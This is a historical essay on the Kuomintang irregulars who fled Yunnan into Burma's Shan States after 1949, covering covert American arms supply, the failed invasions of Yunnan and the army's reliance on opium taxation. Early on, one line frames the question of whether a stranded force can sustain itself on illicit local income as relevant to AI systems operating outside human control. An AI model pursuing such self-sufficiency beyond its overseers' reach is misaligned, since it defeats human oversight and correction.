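# The Kuomintang remnant armies in Burma and the opium economy

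## The Shan States, the opium trade and the Chinese defeat of 1949

The Kuomintang (KMT), or Nationalist Party, governed China until 1949, when it lost the civil war to the Communists and withdrew to Taiwan. Several thousand of its soldiers instead crossed the mountains from Yunnan province into the Shan States of eastern Burma. They recruited local men and grew into an irregular army of about 12,000. Taiwan and the United States armed them, and opium funded a growing share of their upkeep. Part of the force survived in northern Thailand as a trading and border army into the 1980s.

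Their history bears on whether a stranded force can survive without its home society, or metropole, if it finds an illegal income locally, a question researchers have begun to ask even about AI systems running outside human control. A metropole sends or backs a distant force and supplies it with money, arms, people, protection and orders. Money covers pay and food. People means recruits, and also the trained officers whom a force cannot easily raise from hill villages. Protection may be an army that would come to the rescue, or only diplomats who can persuade a stronger enemy to hold off. Orders settle who commands and what the force is for. Opium could obviously bring in money, but it is much less clear that money could buy the other four, and in 1949 even the opium income was not readily available to an army.

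### Princes, valleys and hills

The Shan States were a block of small principalities bordering China, Laos and Siam, which became Thailand in 1939. *The Rise of the Bo* (Buchanan 2017), a study of the region's armed strongmen, gives their area as 60,155 square miles (about 156,000 square kilometres), roughly the size of Nepal. The Salween river runs through them from north to south. There was little government west of the river and almost none to the east, towards the Chinese border.

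*The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* (McCoy, 1972) describes a population divided by altitude. The Shans, mostly Buddhists who speak a language close to Thai, grew irrigated rice on the valley floors, and the surplus fed towns and small courts. On the ridges above them, the Wa, Lahu, Palaung and other peoples burned off forest to plant dry rice, tea and opium, and moved on when the soil was exhausted. Each of the larger valleys had a hereditary prince, called a *saopha* in Shan and a *sawbwa* in Burmese. Most hill villages owed allegiance to a prince, because the princes controlled local commerce and had more soldiers, but the princes never had firm control over the remote ridges.

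The British annexed the Shan States in 1886 without really conquering them. In November 1887 two columns of about 250 men each set off through the hills and, according to McCoy, bluffed the princes (he counts thirty-four) into allegiance. The princes kept their domestic powers, while the British took control of foreign policy and the right to build railways. The British kept no permanent administration in the Wa country east of the Salween, and Buchanan finds that they did not try to govern it before 1935.

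Burma became independent in January 1948 under a constitution drafted in little more than three months the year before. It joined the principalities into a single Shan State but left the princes, by then thirty-three of them, in charge of revenue, justice and police. The princes also chose the Shan members of the upper house of parliament from among themselves. The most contentious provision gave the Shan State the right to hold a referendum on secession after ten years. A new state government nominally had authority over the princes, but its senior officials worked from Rangoon, the national capital, until April 1951. Buchanan cites a Shan scholar's observation that some villages had hardly any contact with it as late as 1959. Foreign troops crossing the border from Yunnan would therefore have faced, at most, a prince's police.

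The national army could not easily help either, because it was fighting elsewhere for the government's survival. Buchanan reproduces estimates that rebel strength across Burma grew from 3,000 men in March 1948 to 15,000 by that August and 45,500 by 1950. The 1950 total included about 10,000 Communists, 10,000 men of the Karen National Defence Organization, which fought for the Karen minority, and 15,000 from one faction of a militia that had turned against the government. The numbers are suspiciously round, but nobody disputes the trend. In 1949 the fighting spread into the Shan States, where Karen, Kachin, Pa-O and Communist bands took up arms.

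### Opium as a crop and as money

Opium is the dried sap of the poppy's seed pod. The Yunnan variety needs cool air, which at this latitude means land above 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). The hill peoples could therefore grow it, but the Shans in the valleys could not. Before the Second World War, the main growing areas were the Wa hills and Kokang, both east of the Salween along the Chinese border, and Loi Maw, west of the river.

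Most of the growers raised opium because they could not grow enough rice. In the hills east of the Salween, rice often ran short for three or four months of the year, and families bartered opium for food. Buchanan gives several reasons why the poppy suited this purpose. It yields a crop within four months, while tea and coffee take years. Raw opium keeps for several years, so a household can bury it until soldiers leave or prices recover. It is also valuable enough for its weight to be worth carrying a long way over bad paths. However, the harvest takes a great deal of hand labour, and rain at the wrong moment can destroy half of it. Farmers elsewhere who had good rice land often refused to grow it.

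Opium was also unusual in that the buyer came to the farmer. Muslim traders from Yunnan had led mule caravans through these hills since at least the eighteenth century, bringing salt, kerosene and sewing needles and leaving with opium, chili peppers and wildlife products. Some settled and opened shops. In most villages the shopkeeper was the only source of credit. He would advance rice in spring against a share of the next opium crop, at interest that one United Nations report put at ten to twenty percent a month. The traders bore the risk of transporting the opium, and they gathered the small harvests of many scattered households into a few mule trains on a few tracks. An armed group could therefore hold a pass and charge the caravans, which was much faster than robbing a thousand hill farms.

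People in the hills used opium as currency too, and armies had noticed this before the KMT arrived. Collins (2017), in *Empire, war, decolonisation and the birth of the illicit opium trade*, found a complaint in the British archives from April 1945 that American forces in Burma were paying for goods and labour with opium "freely and in large quantities". British units, under orders not to do so except in rare cases, could not hire the same men. The State Department replied that it had only recently learned of the practice and that commanders now had instructions to stop. (Washington was at that moment pressing London to prohibit opium in Burma outright.)

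The hills produced little opium. Buchanan's compilation gives 12.7 tons for the whole of Burma in 1939, while the figures Collins cites show Chinese farmers producing about 14,500 metric tons a year by around 1879. Estimates for the Shan hills are unreliable because British officials counted least where the most poppy grew, and the real harvest may have been much larger. Still, the hills were on the fringe of the Chinese opium economy, and their crop was grown chiefly for barter and home use. The large increase in output came only in the 1950s, after the irregulars had arrived. An army that wanted to live off opium in 1949 would have found working routes, merchants and credit, but a harvest too small to support many soldiers.

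### A ban that stopped at the Salween

British policy had left the opium trade partly legal. In Burma proper, the colonial government sold Indian opium through licensed shops to registered users, who numbered 55,000 in 1930. A League of Nations commission estimated that another 45,000 people used opium smuggled from China or the Shan States. The government monopoly earned little by regional standards, under one percent of colonial revenue in 1939, and smuggled opium kept undercutting it.

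In 1923, after the princes had refused for years, the British secured an opium law for the Shan States. Growers had to register, and the state was to buy the entire crop. McCoy credits the law with cutting the harvest from 37 tons in 1926 to 8 tons in 1936. But Collins notes that it did not apply east of the Salween, where officials judged their political control too weak and saw no other crop that farmers could sell. This considerably weakens McCoy's claim, since some of the recorded fall may be a fall in what the British could count. London had also warned its officials in 1919 not to press restrictions to the point of serious unrest, and the princes had strong reasons to stall, since they took part of the hill harvest as tribute and earned a good share of their personal income by exporting it.

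The arrangement pushed Shan opium toward Siam. Scott (2010), in *Operation Paper*, notes that the British banned opium use inside Burma but went on taxing the Shan States, and concludes that they tacitly encouraged export to the Thai market. The effect is hard to doubt, but the archival record in Collins suggests more helplessness than design. In the early 1930s officials in Burma proposed to buy the Shan crop openly and sell the surplus to Siam, French Indochina and the Dutch East Indies. The India Office in London and the Government of India both refused, arguing that the plan would breach international treaties and that the hills were too weakly governed for it to work. The remaining policy was to leave the frontier smugglers alone. The treaties became more awkward after 1937, when Burma separated from India and, as Maule (2002) explains in *British Policy Discussions on the Opium Question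 in the Federated Shan States*, its own government had to answer for the opium grown beyond the Salween.

Independent Burma inherited these confused opium arrangements largely unchanged. An act of 1950 banned opium consumption, but licensed companies kept buying opium west of the Salween and selling it within the Shan State until the mid-1960s. The government could do nothing about the poppy fields east of the river.

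### The Thai opium monopoly

The Thai state, directly or indirectly, bought the opium carried south along the mule tracks. King Rama II of Siam had banned opium in 1811, and a later king threatened major traffickers with death in 1839, but British merchant captains brought it in and the British embassy made sure they went free. In 1852 King Mongkut gave way and leased a royal opium franchise to a Chinese merchant. The government took over the business in 1907. According to McCoy, imports from India reached a record 147 tons in 1913, the country had 200,000 addicts by 1929, and opium supplied between 15 and 20 percent of tax revenue.

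The monopoly's weakness was that its opium was expensive. Under the franchise, licensees had to buy raw opium from the government, which imported it from India. *Prince Sithiporn's Memorandum on Opium in Siam* (Sithiporn 2009), an official's paper from the early 1920s, records that licensees were often tempted to buy Yunnan opium instead, which came through Kengtung, the largest of the Shan principalities, and the rest of the Shan States. This cheap opium was so plentiful that the monopoly had to set its prices by it, and addicts paid more the farther they lived from the northern frontier. Anyone who could move opium south could therefore profit, and the profits grew as Siam, under foreign pressure, shrank the legal trade. By 1938 the monopoly was importing only 32 tons and earning 8 percent of government revenue from it, but people still smoked opium, and McCoy judges that the cuts mainly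 gave smugglers more business.

Thailand declared war on Britain in January 1942 and, with Japan's permission, occupied the neighbouring Shan states of Kengtung and Mongpan. Scott argues that the Thai opium monopoly could now get opium only from the Shan States, and that this helps explain the invasion. He is probably overstating this. The last pre-war estimate put the Shan crop at well under half of what the monopoly had imported in 1938, and McCoy reports that caravans from Yunnan kept crossing the border throughout the war. The Chinese Nationalist government was even selling large quantities of opium to the Japanese army it was fighting.

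The Nationalist Chinese 93rd Division, headquartered at Meng Hai, faced the Thai Northern Army across the Yunnan frontier. The two sides stopped shooting at each other in early 1943. When Khap Kunchon, a Thai officer working with the American wartime intelligence service, reached Meng Hai in the spring of 1944, he found that Thai officers had been maintaining the truce with gifts of whisky, cigarettes and guns. He wrote from Meng Hai to a former student in the Northern Army, urging the Thais to change sides when the moment came. Scott traces an unbroken collaboration between the two armies to that letter.

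Scott thinks opium was the reason for the truce, because both armies were in the trade. His evidence is circumstantial. An American observer reported that Lung Yun, the warlord of Yunnan, and his cousin Lu Han were smuggling opium into Burma and Thailand. But the historian E. Bruce Reynolds, whose archival work supplies much of Scott's story, does not mention opium in connection with the ceasefire, and Scott can only explain the omission as tact. The soldiers also had other reasons to stop fighting, since they were at the far edge of a war that Japan was beginning to lose. The acquaintance between the two armies is well documented, and it lasted. By Scott's account, every military leader of Thailand from the coup of November 1947 until 1975 had been an officer of the Northern Army. Any Chinese force that came to the Thai border to sell opium would therefore be dealing with a government of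 men who had served on that frontier.

### Yunnan, December 1949

The Nationalist soldiers came from Yunnan, where armies had long relied on opium for money. According to Collins, military governors across China permitted and even encouraged poppy growing from 1917 so that farmers could pay the taxes that financed the troops. In 1935 the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek announced a plan to end opium within six years, and war with Japan broke out two years later. His government declared success in the areas it held, but British officials did not believe this and regarded Yunnan as the chief obstacle to controlling opium anywhere in the region. Officers from Yunnan would have known contraband finance, the practice of funding an armed group from illegal goods, before they reached Burma.

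Late in 1949 Yunnan was one of the last mainland provinces under Nationalist control. Its governor, Lu Han, whom the American observer had named as a smuggler, defected to the Communists in December. The Nationalist position in the province collapsed, the People's Liberation Army marched in, and the KMT units that could still move retreated toward the borders of Burma and French Indochina. Men of the 93rd Division were among those who headed for Kengtung.

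## Retreat into Burma, covert American arms and the failed invasions of Yunnan, 1949 to 1952

### Two ways out of Yunnan

When Lu Han changed sides on 9 December 1949, the Nationalists still had two armies in Yunnan, the Eighth, under General Li Mi, and the Twenty-Sixth, which included the 93rd Division. Lu Han seized both commanders. Qin (覃) records in *《金三角國軍血淚史》的〈年表〉*, a day-by-day chronology built from Taiwanese archives and veterans' memoirs, that the two armies then attacked Kunming, the provincial capital, and broke into it on 19 December. Lu Han had already released Li Mi but kept Li Mi's wife as a hostage. He now freed the Twenty-Sixth's commander, who ordered his army to pull back that night, and the attack collapsed.

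The Nationalist command planned to start flying the Twenty-Sixth Army to Hainan on 15 January 1950. Communist troops reached the airfield the next morning, after only the first groups had left. The Eighth Army marched west and lost most of its men at a river crossing on 20 January. The main body of the Twenty-Sixth crossed into French Indochina, where the French disarmed the men, moved them to the coast and later interned them on the island of Phu Quoc.

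On 25 January the army's commander, by then in French hands, radioed the 93rd Division not to enter Indochina under any circumstances and to find a base in the far south-west of Yunnan, so the division turned west. Another regiment received the same warning, but one of its battalions slipped over the border in the night, and the regiment's commander went after it and ended up in Indochina too. A regiment of Eighth Army survivors under Li Kuo-hui, which had been marching alongside, carried on without them.

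The 93rd Division came close to escaping by air. On 17 February three Nationalist aircraft made a trial flight to a nearby airstrip. The airlift was due to start the next day, but the Communists attacked that night. About 400 men of the division reached Burma on 19 February with six machine guns and a few dozen rifles. Li Kuo-hui's regiment crossed the border five days later, and the two groups met near the Thai border at the end of the month.

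Estimates of how many Nationalist troops retreated into Burma vary, probably mostly because stragglers kept arriving for months. Burma's complaint, which the United Nations circulated as *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1953), gives about 1,700. *Post-colonial transition, aid and the cold war in South-East Asia* (Foley, 2007) gives about 2,000. The Nationalist foreign minister, George Yeh, reported 2,200 to his own government in August 1950, and *KMT Invasion of 1950*, a short Burmese history from Lost Footsteps, gives 2,500.

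International law required a neutral country to disarm and intern foreign soldiers who crossed its border. The French had an army in place to enforce this rule, but Burma had almost no forces in Kengtung, the principality the irregulars had entered.

### Li Mi's command

The senior officers left. Burmese police arrested the commander of the 93rd Division on 20 February, local Chinese residents bailed him out, and in early March he slipped into Thailand and returned to Taiwan. The men he left behind radioed Taipei for supplies. Taipei replied that it could not airdrop any and wired 50,000 baht to its military attaché in Bangkok.

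By then Li Mi had reached Taiwan. He came from Yunnan, and the government had made him governor of the province in December, shortly before losing it. On 1 February he asked Chiang Kai-shek for permission to go to the border with eight officers and collect what was left of the army. He travelled secretly by ship to Hong Kong and flew on to Bangkok in April. Chiang wrote on Li Mi's plan for re-entering Yunnan that the government could not afford it and that Li Mi should draw up another. Li Mi also wanted to revive the Eighth Army's title. The defence staff had no objection, provided that the army found its own food and pay and returned to the mainland first.

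From May, Taipei sent only 100,000 baht a month. An officer who had come from the border told the defence ministry that the troops needed 150,000 to 200,000. The day after Li Mi learned the amount, he asked for double, and Taipei agreed on 1 July. The new sum came to about 90 baht a month for each of the 2,200 men, to cover everything. Li Mi had to leave Thailand when his visa ran out, and he was in Hong Kong from 19 May to 21 July. By Qin's dating, he first reached his troops on 11 August, so Li Kuo-hui fought that summer's battles without him.

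### The Burmese ultimatum and the loss of Tachilek

Burma had strong reasons to act quickly. It had recognised the Communist government on 17 December 1949, and the Nationalists broke off relations the same night. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister, had already warned that any country sheltering Nationalist troops would have to accept the consequences. In March 1950 Beijing asked Burma to disarm the irregulars or expel them. The Burmese feared that if Burma did neither, Chinese troops would cross the border to do it themselves.

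Burmese officers told the irregulars to leave or be interned. The irregulars sent their civilian adviser, Ting Tsuo-shou, to Kengtung for talks on 3 June. The Burmese arrested him the next day, along with more than a thousand Chinese residents, and on 12 June they gave the irregulars until noon on the 13th to hand over their weapons. Air attacks began on the 13th. On the 14th, according to Qin, the irregulars shot down the aircraft of the Burmese air force commander. Three companies of Burmese infantry attacked two days later in fourteen trucks and four jeeps, and failed. The Burmese lost more than a hundred dead in a larger attack on 26 June. In early July heavy rain left the Burmese armoured vehicles stuck in the mud. The army's commander, Ne Win, then took charge in person, and within two days the irregulars had ambushed two of his battalions on a night march.

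Most of these details come from Li Kuo-hui's memoir, and his body counts deserve some suspicion, but American telegrams confirm the general course of events. In late July, Acheson (1950), the American secretary of state, reported that Burma had committed about 1,000 men to disarming the irregulars by force and that the irregulars were successfully resisting.

They were also running out of ammunition. *The Chargé in China (Strong) to the Secretary of State* (Strong, 1950), an American diplomat's telegram from Taipei, recounts a conversation with Yeh on 11 August. Taipei had tried to buy ammunition for the troops from Thailand, but Thailand refused after considering the request for ten days. The French had at first seemed willing to let the troops into Laos, then changed their minds. A rebel group in Burma was supplying them with ammunition instead, and wanted them to join an attack on the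 port of Moulmein.

Taipei had ordered the troops on 3 August to return to Yunnan by the 14th, but they did not go. Yeh told Strong that Li Mi had threatened to resign if anyone ordered him to make them surrender, and agreed with Strong that the Nationalist government had no control over them. The concession was convenient for Yeh, who observed in the same conversation that if Burma went to the United Nations, his government could say that the troops had disobeyed it. Taipei could not command the irregulars from Taiwan, but it could have stopped paying them and chose not to. It had doubled their allowance only six weeks earlier and had given Li Mi a diplomatic passport in late July.

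In the second half of 1950 the Burmese army drove the irregulars out of Tachilek, the border town where they had their headquarters. McCoy adds that about 200 of them fled to Laos, where the French interned them. Taiwanese military writers nonetheless treat the campaign as a victory. Cao, Pan and Pan (曹, 潘, 潘), in *非正規作戰Ⅱ*, a study of guerrilla warfare, argue that an irregular force defeated an army that controlled the air and forced it to stop fighting. Both accounts can be true, because the irregulars seem to have won most of the engagements but could not replace the ammunition they used, while the Burmese could keep advancing down the road from Kengtung.

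The irregulars next moved to Mong Hsat, which was much harder to reach. It lay in the hills about forty miles (65 kilometres) west of Tachilek, and the Burmese force in Kengtung was too weak to pursue them there. The town was the seat of a small Shan principality, and its valley had rice land that could feed a garrison. The Thai border was only about fifteen miles away, so supplies could come in by mule. Above all, Mong Hsat had an airstrip from the Second World War. Cao, Pan and Pan write that roving guerrilla warfare suits only the opening phase of a campaign, and that guerrillas need a base to win. The irregulars now had a base, but they still had few weapons.

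### How Operation Paper began

The weapons came from the United States. American officials had considered covert help for anti-Communist Chinese well before Mong Hsat became known. Cox (1969), in *Civil Air Transport (CAT)*, an internal history for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), quotes a policy that President Truman approved in March 1949. It ruled out military support for any Chinese regime unless it was willing to resist the Communists with or without American aid, but favoured working through "indigenous Chinese elements" and sending any American support through secret channels. The State Department took this to mean mainly propaganda.

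In April 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, recommended covert aid to local anti-Communist forces in South-East Asia. The historian Daniel Fineman, quoted by Scott, says that arms began to reach the irregulars soon afterwards, months before the president approved any such programme. Burma did complain that August that it had found an American officer from the Bangkok embassy in its northern hills without permission. But Yeh told Strong the same month that the irregulars relied on Burmese rebels for ammunition, so if American arms were already arriving, there cannot have been many.

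The Korean War broke out in June 1950, and by November large Chinese forces were fighting American troops. The Office of Policy Coordination (OPC), a covert-action office that the National Security Council had created in 1948, proposed to arm the irregulars and send them into Yunnan to make Beijing divert soldiers from Korea. Richard Stilwell, who headed the OPC's Far East division, and Desmond FitzGerald were among the plan's main supporters. Claire Chennault, an American general who had commanded an air force in wartime China and was close to Chiang, had been lobbying for a similar plan and spoke publicly of catching China in "giant pincers" between Korea and Burma.

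The new director of the CIA, Walter Bedell Smith, had just begun to bring OPC under his authority. He thought the plan too risky and tried to stop it, but Truman overruled him in November 1950. The programme, Operation Paper, began in January 1951.

Scott attributes the decision to a small cabal inside OPC. Few people knew of it, but the Joint Chiefs supported the proposal and the president approved it. The decision also fitted American policy. Foley notes that the National Security Council recommended "all practicable covert aid" to anti-Communist guerrillas in China in January 1951, and that OPC's budget grew from under $5 million in 1949 to $82 million in 1952. OPC could therefore afford to try an operation that was unlikely to succeed.

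William Corson, a marine officer who had worked with the CIA, later said the planners had ignored that Truman had turned down Chiang's offer of troops for Korea, that the operation violated Burma's neutrality, and that the soldiers were unfit for the job. Corson was a hostile source, but the attacks on Yunnan would confirm his last point.

### The airline, the front company and the supply route

OPC did not want American military aircraft to be seen flying to Burma, so it used a commercial airline, Civil Air Transport. Chennault and a partner, Whiting Willauer, had founded the airline in 1946 to carry relief supplies from China's ports to the interior. Its pilots soon began filling the empty planes on the way back with cotton, hog bristles and tobacco to sell at the coast. The airline lost its routes as the Communists advanced, and by early 1950 it needed money. In March that year the CIA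 paid $350,000 to clear the airline's debts and $400,000 towards future operations, and took a $1 million option on the business.

Alfred Cox, who wrote the CIA history, ran the supply operation. He had joined OPC in 1949 and gone to Asia posing as Chennault's special assistant. He then became vice-president of the airline and, in 1952, its president. The airline continued its ordinary business, which gave its crews a reason to be in Bangkok.

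The CIA also needed a cover for the weapons. It sent a team to Bangkok in August 1950 which, according to *Air America, The Ranch and The Veil of Secrecy*, agreed to equip and train 350 Thai police and soldiers. The aid went through a newly created CIA company, usually called Sea Supply. Paul Helliwell, a Miami lawyer and wartime intelligence officer, set it up, and Sherman Joost managed it in Bangkok. Because the company did supply the Thai police, nobody at the docks had reason to question its crates of rifles. The police chief, Phao Sriyanon, was one of the Northern Army officers who had dealt with the 93rd Division during the war.

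According to Foley, aircraft brought weapons, ammunition and men from Japan and Taiwan to Bangkok and then to Chiang Mai and Chiang Rai in northern Thailand, where Thai border troops arranged the last stage into Burma. Opium travelled the other way. In May 1951 British military intelligence in Hong Kong reported that the American army was also sending arms and medical supplies from Okinawa.

Some supplies went directly to the irregulars by air. McCoy cites Burmese intelligence reports from early 1951 of unmarked transport planes making at least five parachute drops a week at Mong Hsat. Late that year the irregulars improved the old airstrip so that larger aircraft could land, and the Burmese then counted two flights a week direct from Taiwan. These are estimates by an enemy watching from a distance, and they don't include tonnages, but they suggest a regular service, as Burma later described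 to the United Nations.

### Keeping the diplomats in the dark

The American embassies in Rangoon and Bangkok did not learn of Truman's decision until well into 1951, when they heard of it from the British and eventually from the Thai prime minister, Phibun. Acheson may not have known either. According to Scott, the historian Victor Kaufman searched the Truman Library, the National Archives and the published diplomatic papers but could not settle the question.

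The secrecy was probably meant to let the American ambassador deny Operation Paper to the Burmese without lying. In September 1950 Washington had signed an agreement to give Burma economic aid, hoping to strengthen its government against Communism, and that government was at war with the irregulars.

In June 1951 David Key, the American ambassador in Rangoon, asked Acheson to dissociate the United States from any Americans operating with Chinese troops in Burma. By August he was writing that the affair "has cost us heavily in terms of Burmese goodwill and trust" and had achieved nothing to justify the damage.

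Officials in Washington continued to deny American involvement. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Merchant (1951), a senior State Department official for Asia, recorded a visit on 31 July from two British diplomats who plainly did not believe him. One of them proposed to let "bygones be bygones" and have the two countries' secret agents settle the matter together. Merchant replied that he knew of no American involvement. In January 1952 Acheson told his diplomats, in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Burma* (1952), that the flow of arms had stopped or become insignificant and that the department could not find any American citizens involved. A month later the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Legation at Saigon* (1952) called the American position "beyond reproach" and instructed officials abroad to defend it.

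The United States admitted its part in 1964, when Ambassador Henry Byroade told Ne Win, by then Burma's ruler, that it had supported the irregulars from January to August 1951 because of the Korean War. He insisted that all contact had ended on 17 August. That is difficult to believe, because Burmese officials told Day (1952), who was running the Rangoon embassy in Key's absence, that arms smuggling was continuing in January 1952, and the regular flights from Taiwan that McCoy describes began after the August date. The programme may have ended in August 1951 in the form Truman had approved, but supplies continued.

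### The attacks on Yunnan

In the spring of 1951 Li Mi moved most of his men north from Mong Hsat, through the Wa hills, to Mong Mao near the Chinese border. They now called themselves the Yunnan Anti-Communist National Salvation Army. According to McCoy, about 2,000 of them crossed into Yunnan in April with CIA advisers and airdropped supplies. They advanced in two columns and took the town of Kengma without a fight. Chinese forces counter-attacked as the columns continued north, and the irregulars were back in Burma within a month. Li Mi then sent another 2,000 men into southern Yunnan from a second base, Mong Yang, but the Chinese soon drove them out as well.

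The dates are uncertain. Other accounts say the first invasion began in May, and on 31 July Merchant still believed that most of the irregulars were in Yunnan and fighting successfully. By February 1952 the U.S. State Department was describing the venture as "abortive". Accounts also differ on how many times Li Mi invaded. Scott notes that McCoy counts three invasions up to 1952 and the journalist Bertil Lintner seven, perhaps because Lintner includes smaller raids. According to Scott, local militia repelled every attempt with heavy casualties, none got further than sixty miles (about 100 kilometres), and some of the CIA advisers died. There is no reliable count of the dead.

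The size of the invading force is harder to establish. Some accounts say that Li Mi took 20,000 men into Yunnan in May 1951, and at the end of July Seymour Topping of the Associated Press reported about 15,000. McCoy puts the whole army at 4,000 in April. McCoy's figure is much more plausible. In March 1953, after the army had been recruiting for two more years, Burma told the United Nations that there were 12,000 irregulars on its soil, and Burma had every reason to give a high number. An army of 20,000 in 1951 would have had to lose 8,000 men during a period when it was visibly growing. The larger figures may include Communist defectors and anti-Communist bands already inside Yunnan. Li Mi had good reason to claim these men as his own because he was always short of money.

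A force of 4,000 was too small to conquer Yunnan by itself, so the plan depended on the people there rising against the Communists once Nationalist soldiers appeared. A Nationalist official later told a British diplomat that the irregulars had expected the movement to snowball, but "there had been no snowball". Americans in the region were slow to give up the idea. McConaughy (1952), in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (McConaughy) to the Department of State*, wrote in February 1952 that the Yunnanese should by then be disillusioned enough to welcome properly trained troops. He wanted Li Mi to slip small groups into the mountains of Yunnan and supply them from outside. He complained that Li Mi instead seemed to be building a striking force in Burma, where it would probably do more harm than good.

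Li Mi launched the last invasion of Yunnan in August 1952. By McCoy's account, 2,100 men set out from Mong Yang and got about sixty miles into China before they were defeated and returned to Burma.

The attacks probably did not help the Americans in Korea either. Militia did much of the fighting in Yunnan, and Beijing had little need to recall good troops from Korea to deal with a few thousand men at the other end of the country.

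### From 4,000 men to 12,000

The army tripled in size while it was losing in Yunnan. The first new men were Nationalist soldiers who had scattered along the border in 1950 and whom Li Mi's agents gradually found. The agents also looked for local recruits in Kokang and the Wa states. Some joined willingly, including 300 men from Kokang under Olive Yang, a sister of Kokang's ruler.

Taiwan supplied instructors and some trained soldiers. Li Mi went to Taiwan late in 1951 and, according to McCoy, returned within weeks with 700 regular troops on Civil Air Transport planes. In January 1952 Burmese officials told Day about a new group of 900 soldiers whose origin they did not know. These may well have been the same men. In February the State Department said it had no sign of any such movement.

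According to McCoy, the irregulars grew mostly by forcing 8,000 men from the hill peoples into service. That figure appears to be the difference between the original 4,000 men and the later 12,000, which doesn't account for the reinforcements from Taiwan, the volunteers or the men who died in Yunnan. Burma's complaint refers only to "fresh recruits". Foley says that the irregulars preyed on local communities for men as well as supplies, so conscription was probably common even if nobody counted the conscripts. Scott describes the rebuilt 93rd Division as consisting mainly of Muslims from Yunnan, the people who ran many of the mule caravans. That could be true of the original core, but not of an army of 12,000 if most of the later recruits came from the Shan hills.

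Li Mi opened a military school at Mong Hsat in October 1951 to train the new men, and Burma pointed out to the United Nations that the recruits carried new arms that could only have come from abroad. Li Mi now spent much of his time in Taiwan, and his deputy, Lu Kuo-chuan, took charge at Mong Hsat. The Burmese saw Li Mi's journeys as proof that Taipei directed the army. They at least show that Taipei and the army were closer than in August 1950, when Yeh said that messages reached the troops very slowly and that he hoped to have a secret radio working soon.

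### Turning west

The irregulars now had far more men than in 1950 and no prospect of using them in China. Until late 1952 they had stayed east of the Salween, where there was hardly any government to resist them. In the last months of the year they began to cross the river. Burma's complaint to the United Nations describes three movements. Nearly 1,000 men went south-west to the Mawchi area and allied with rebels there. A second group marched north-west, attacking isolated government posts on the way, and tried to settle south of Bhamo until the Burmese army pushed it back. A third attacked the Shan principality of Mong Hsu.

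The Burmese accused the Kuomintang troops of looting, rape and the murder of officials wherever they went. Burma was making a case for condemnation, but Day had also heard in January 1952 that the Wa chiefs were furious with the troops who had fled back among them from Yunnan.

Foley writes that the irregulars set up what amounted to an administration in the areas they held, collected their own taxes and displaced what little authority the Burmese state had. They sold arms and for a time fought alongside the Karen rebels. These activities had little to do with invading China and suited an army that intended to stay in Burma.

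The irregulars also worked against the purpose for which Washington had armed them. Kaufman (2001), in *Trouble in the Golden Triangle*, finds that the United States at first considered them useful for containing Communism, but by 1953 had come to see them as a threat to that policy. By that spring, they were tying down so much of the Burmese army that it could hardly mount a serious operation against anyone else, including Burma's own Communists.

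## How the army lived from opium, 1950 to 1954

By early 1953 the irregulars had about 12,000 men to feed. Taipei's allowance dated from 1950, when there were only 2,200, and the free American weapons did not help feed them. They had to make up much of the shortfall in the Shan hills, where opium was the most valuable cargo a mule could carry.

### Taxing the villages

The irregulars governed the areas they held. When about 500 of them moved into the seat of the principality of Mong Hsu in late 1952, they occupied the prince's residence and took over his tax collection. *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Allison)* repeats this account from the press but adds that the Burmese War Office had confirmed it and that the prince was pressing Rangoon to send troops.

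Most villages dealt with this government mainly by paying it taxes. According to Buchanan, KMT officers told their units to tax nearby villages and take payment in opium. Li Mi told *Time* magazine in 1953 that his forces levied opium taxes on the hill farmers, as Marshall recounts in *Cooking the Books* (2013), a study of American drug intelligence in the Cold War. Princes had long taken part of the hill harvest as tribute, so the demand was familiar.

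Enforcement was harsher. Elaine Lewis, an American missionary who had lived in eastern Shan State since 1947, wrote ten years later that when a village could not pay, soldiers sometimes executed the headman or burned the village down. Adrian Cowell, a documentary film-maker who first visited in 1958, described quotas that headmen had to fill on pain of death. Lewis is the better witness because she was living there at the time, and she described the violence as less systematic than Cowell did.

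A tax paid in opium could raise output even where a higher price might not. Hill families seldom hired help and grew poppy mainly to cover their rice shortages. Cowell noticed that among some peoples production often fell when the price rose, presumably because a smaller harvest then bought the same amount of rice. Under a quota, a family had to grow the soldiers' opium on top of its own. If it fell short, it had to buy opium from other growers to pay the tax, and Lewis observed that this created a second market in the hills. Farmers with opium to spare had a reason to plant more.

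French officials had already tried something similar in Laos. From 1940 they raised the head tax in the main poppy province and accepted opium in payment, and the harvest grew from around fifteen tons to forty. The French also offered growers very high prices and handed out seed, so the increase can't be attributed to coercion alone.

The irregulars took food as well. A CIA report of December 1953 describes units in the Wa hills and around Mong Hsat calling the headmen together and ordering them to collect rice in exchange for receipts, which the army would honour once the Nationalists had defeated the Chinese Communists. Elsewhere KMT buyers sometimes paid cash, but well below the market price. Armed groups throughout the Shan State, including the Burmese army, also seized livestock and forced villagers to carry loads, often when they needed to work their own fields. Lewis wrote that the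 districts where Nationalist troops operated were growing steadily poorer and that the people of some villages had fled. Families that lost rice to soldiers had to buy more, usually by selling opium, so the food seizures probably increased the poppy crop too.

Buchanan argues that coercion of this kind explains where and when the opium boom began. Commercial growing took off first east of the Salween, in Kokang, the Wa hills and the borderlands, in the early to mid-1950s, and became widespread west of the river only after 1963. This fits the argument, because the irregulars were strongest in the east. But poppies had also long been grown in the east, and refugees from Yunnan were settling there on land that was often too poor for rice. They would have grown opium whether or not anyone taxed them. The irregulars certainly taxed opium, but we can't tell from the geography how much of the increase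 the tax caused.

### From the hills to the border

The price of opium rose about sevenfold between the hills and Bangkok. CIA estimates for 1955, which Buchanan reproduces, put a kilogram at $15 in the hills, $44 in the town of Kengtung, $59 at the Thai border, $76 in Chiang Mai and $106 in Bangkok. The irregulars could make up to $44 a kilogram by buying from farmers and selling at the border. They could keep the full $59 on opium they had collected as tax.

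In the older trade, farmers sold opium to petty traders, who sold it to a smaller number of richer merchants. McCoy writes in *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* that disciplined military organisations took the business from "bands of illiterate mountain traders". This probably exaggerates the change. Some of the irregulars came from the same Yunnanese Muslim communities as the caravan traders, and many of those traders may have joined the army or worked under its protection.

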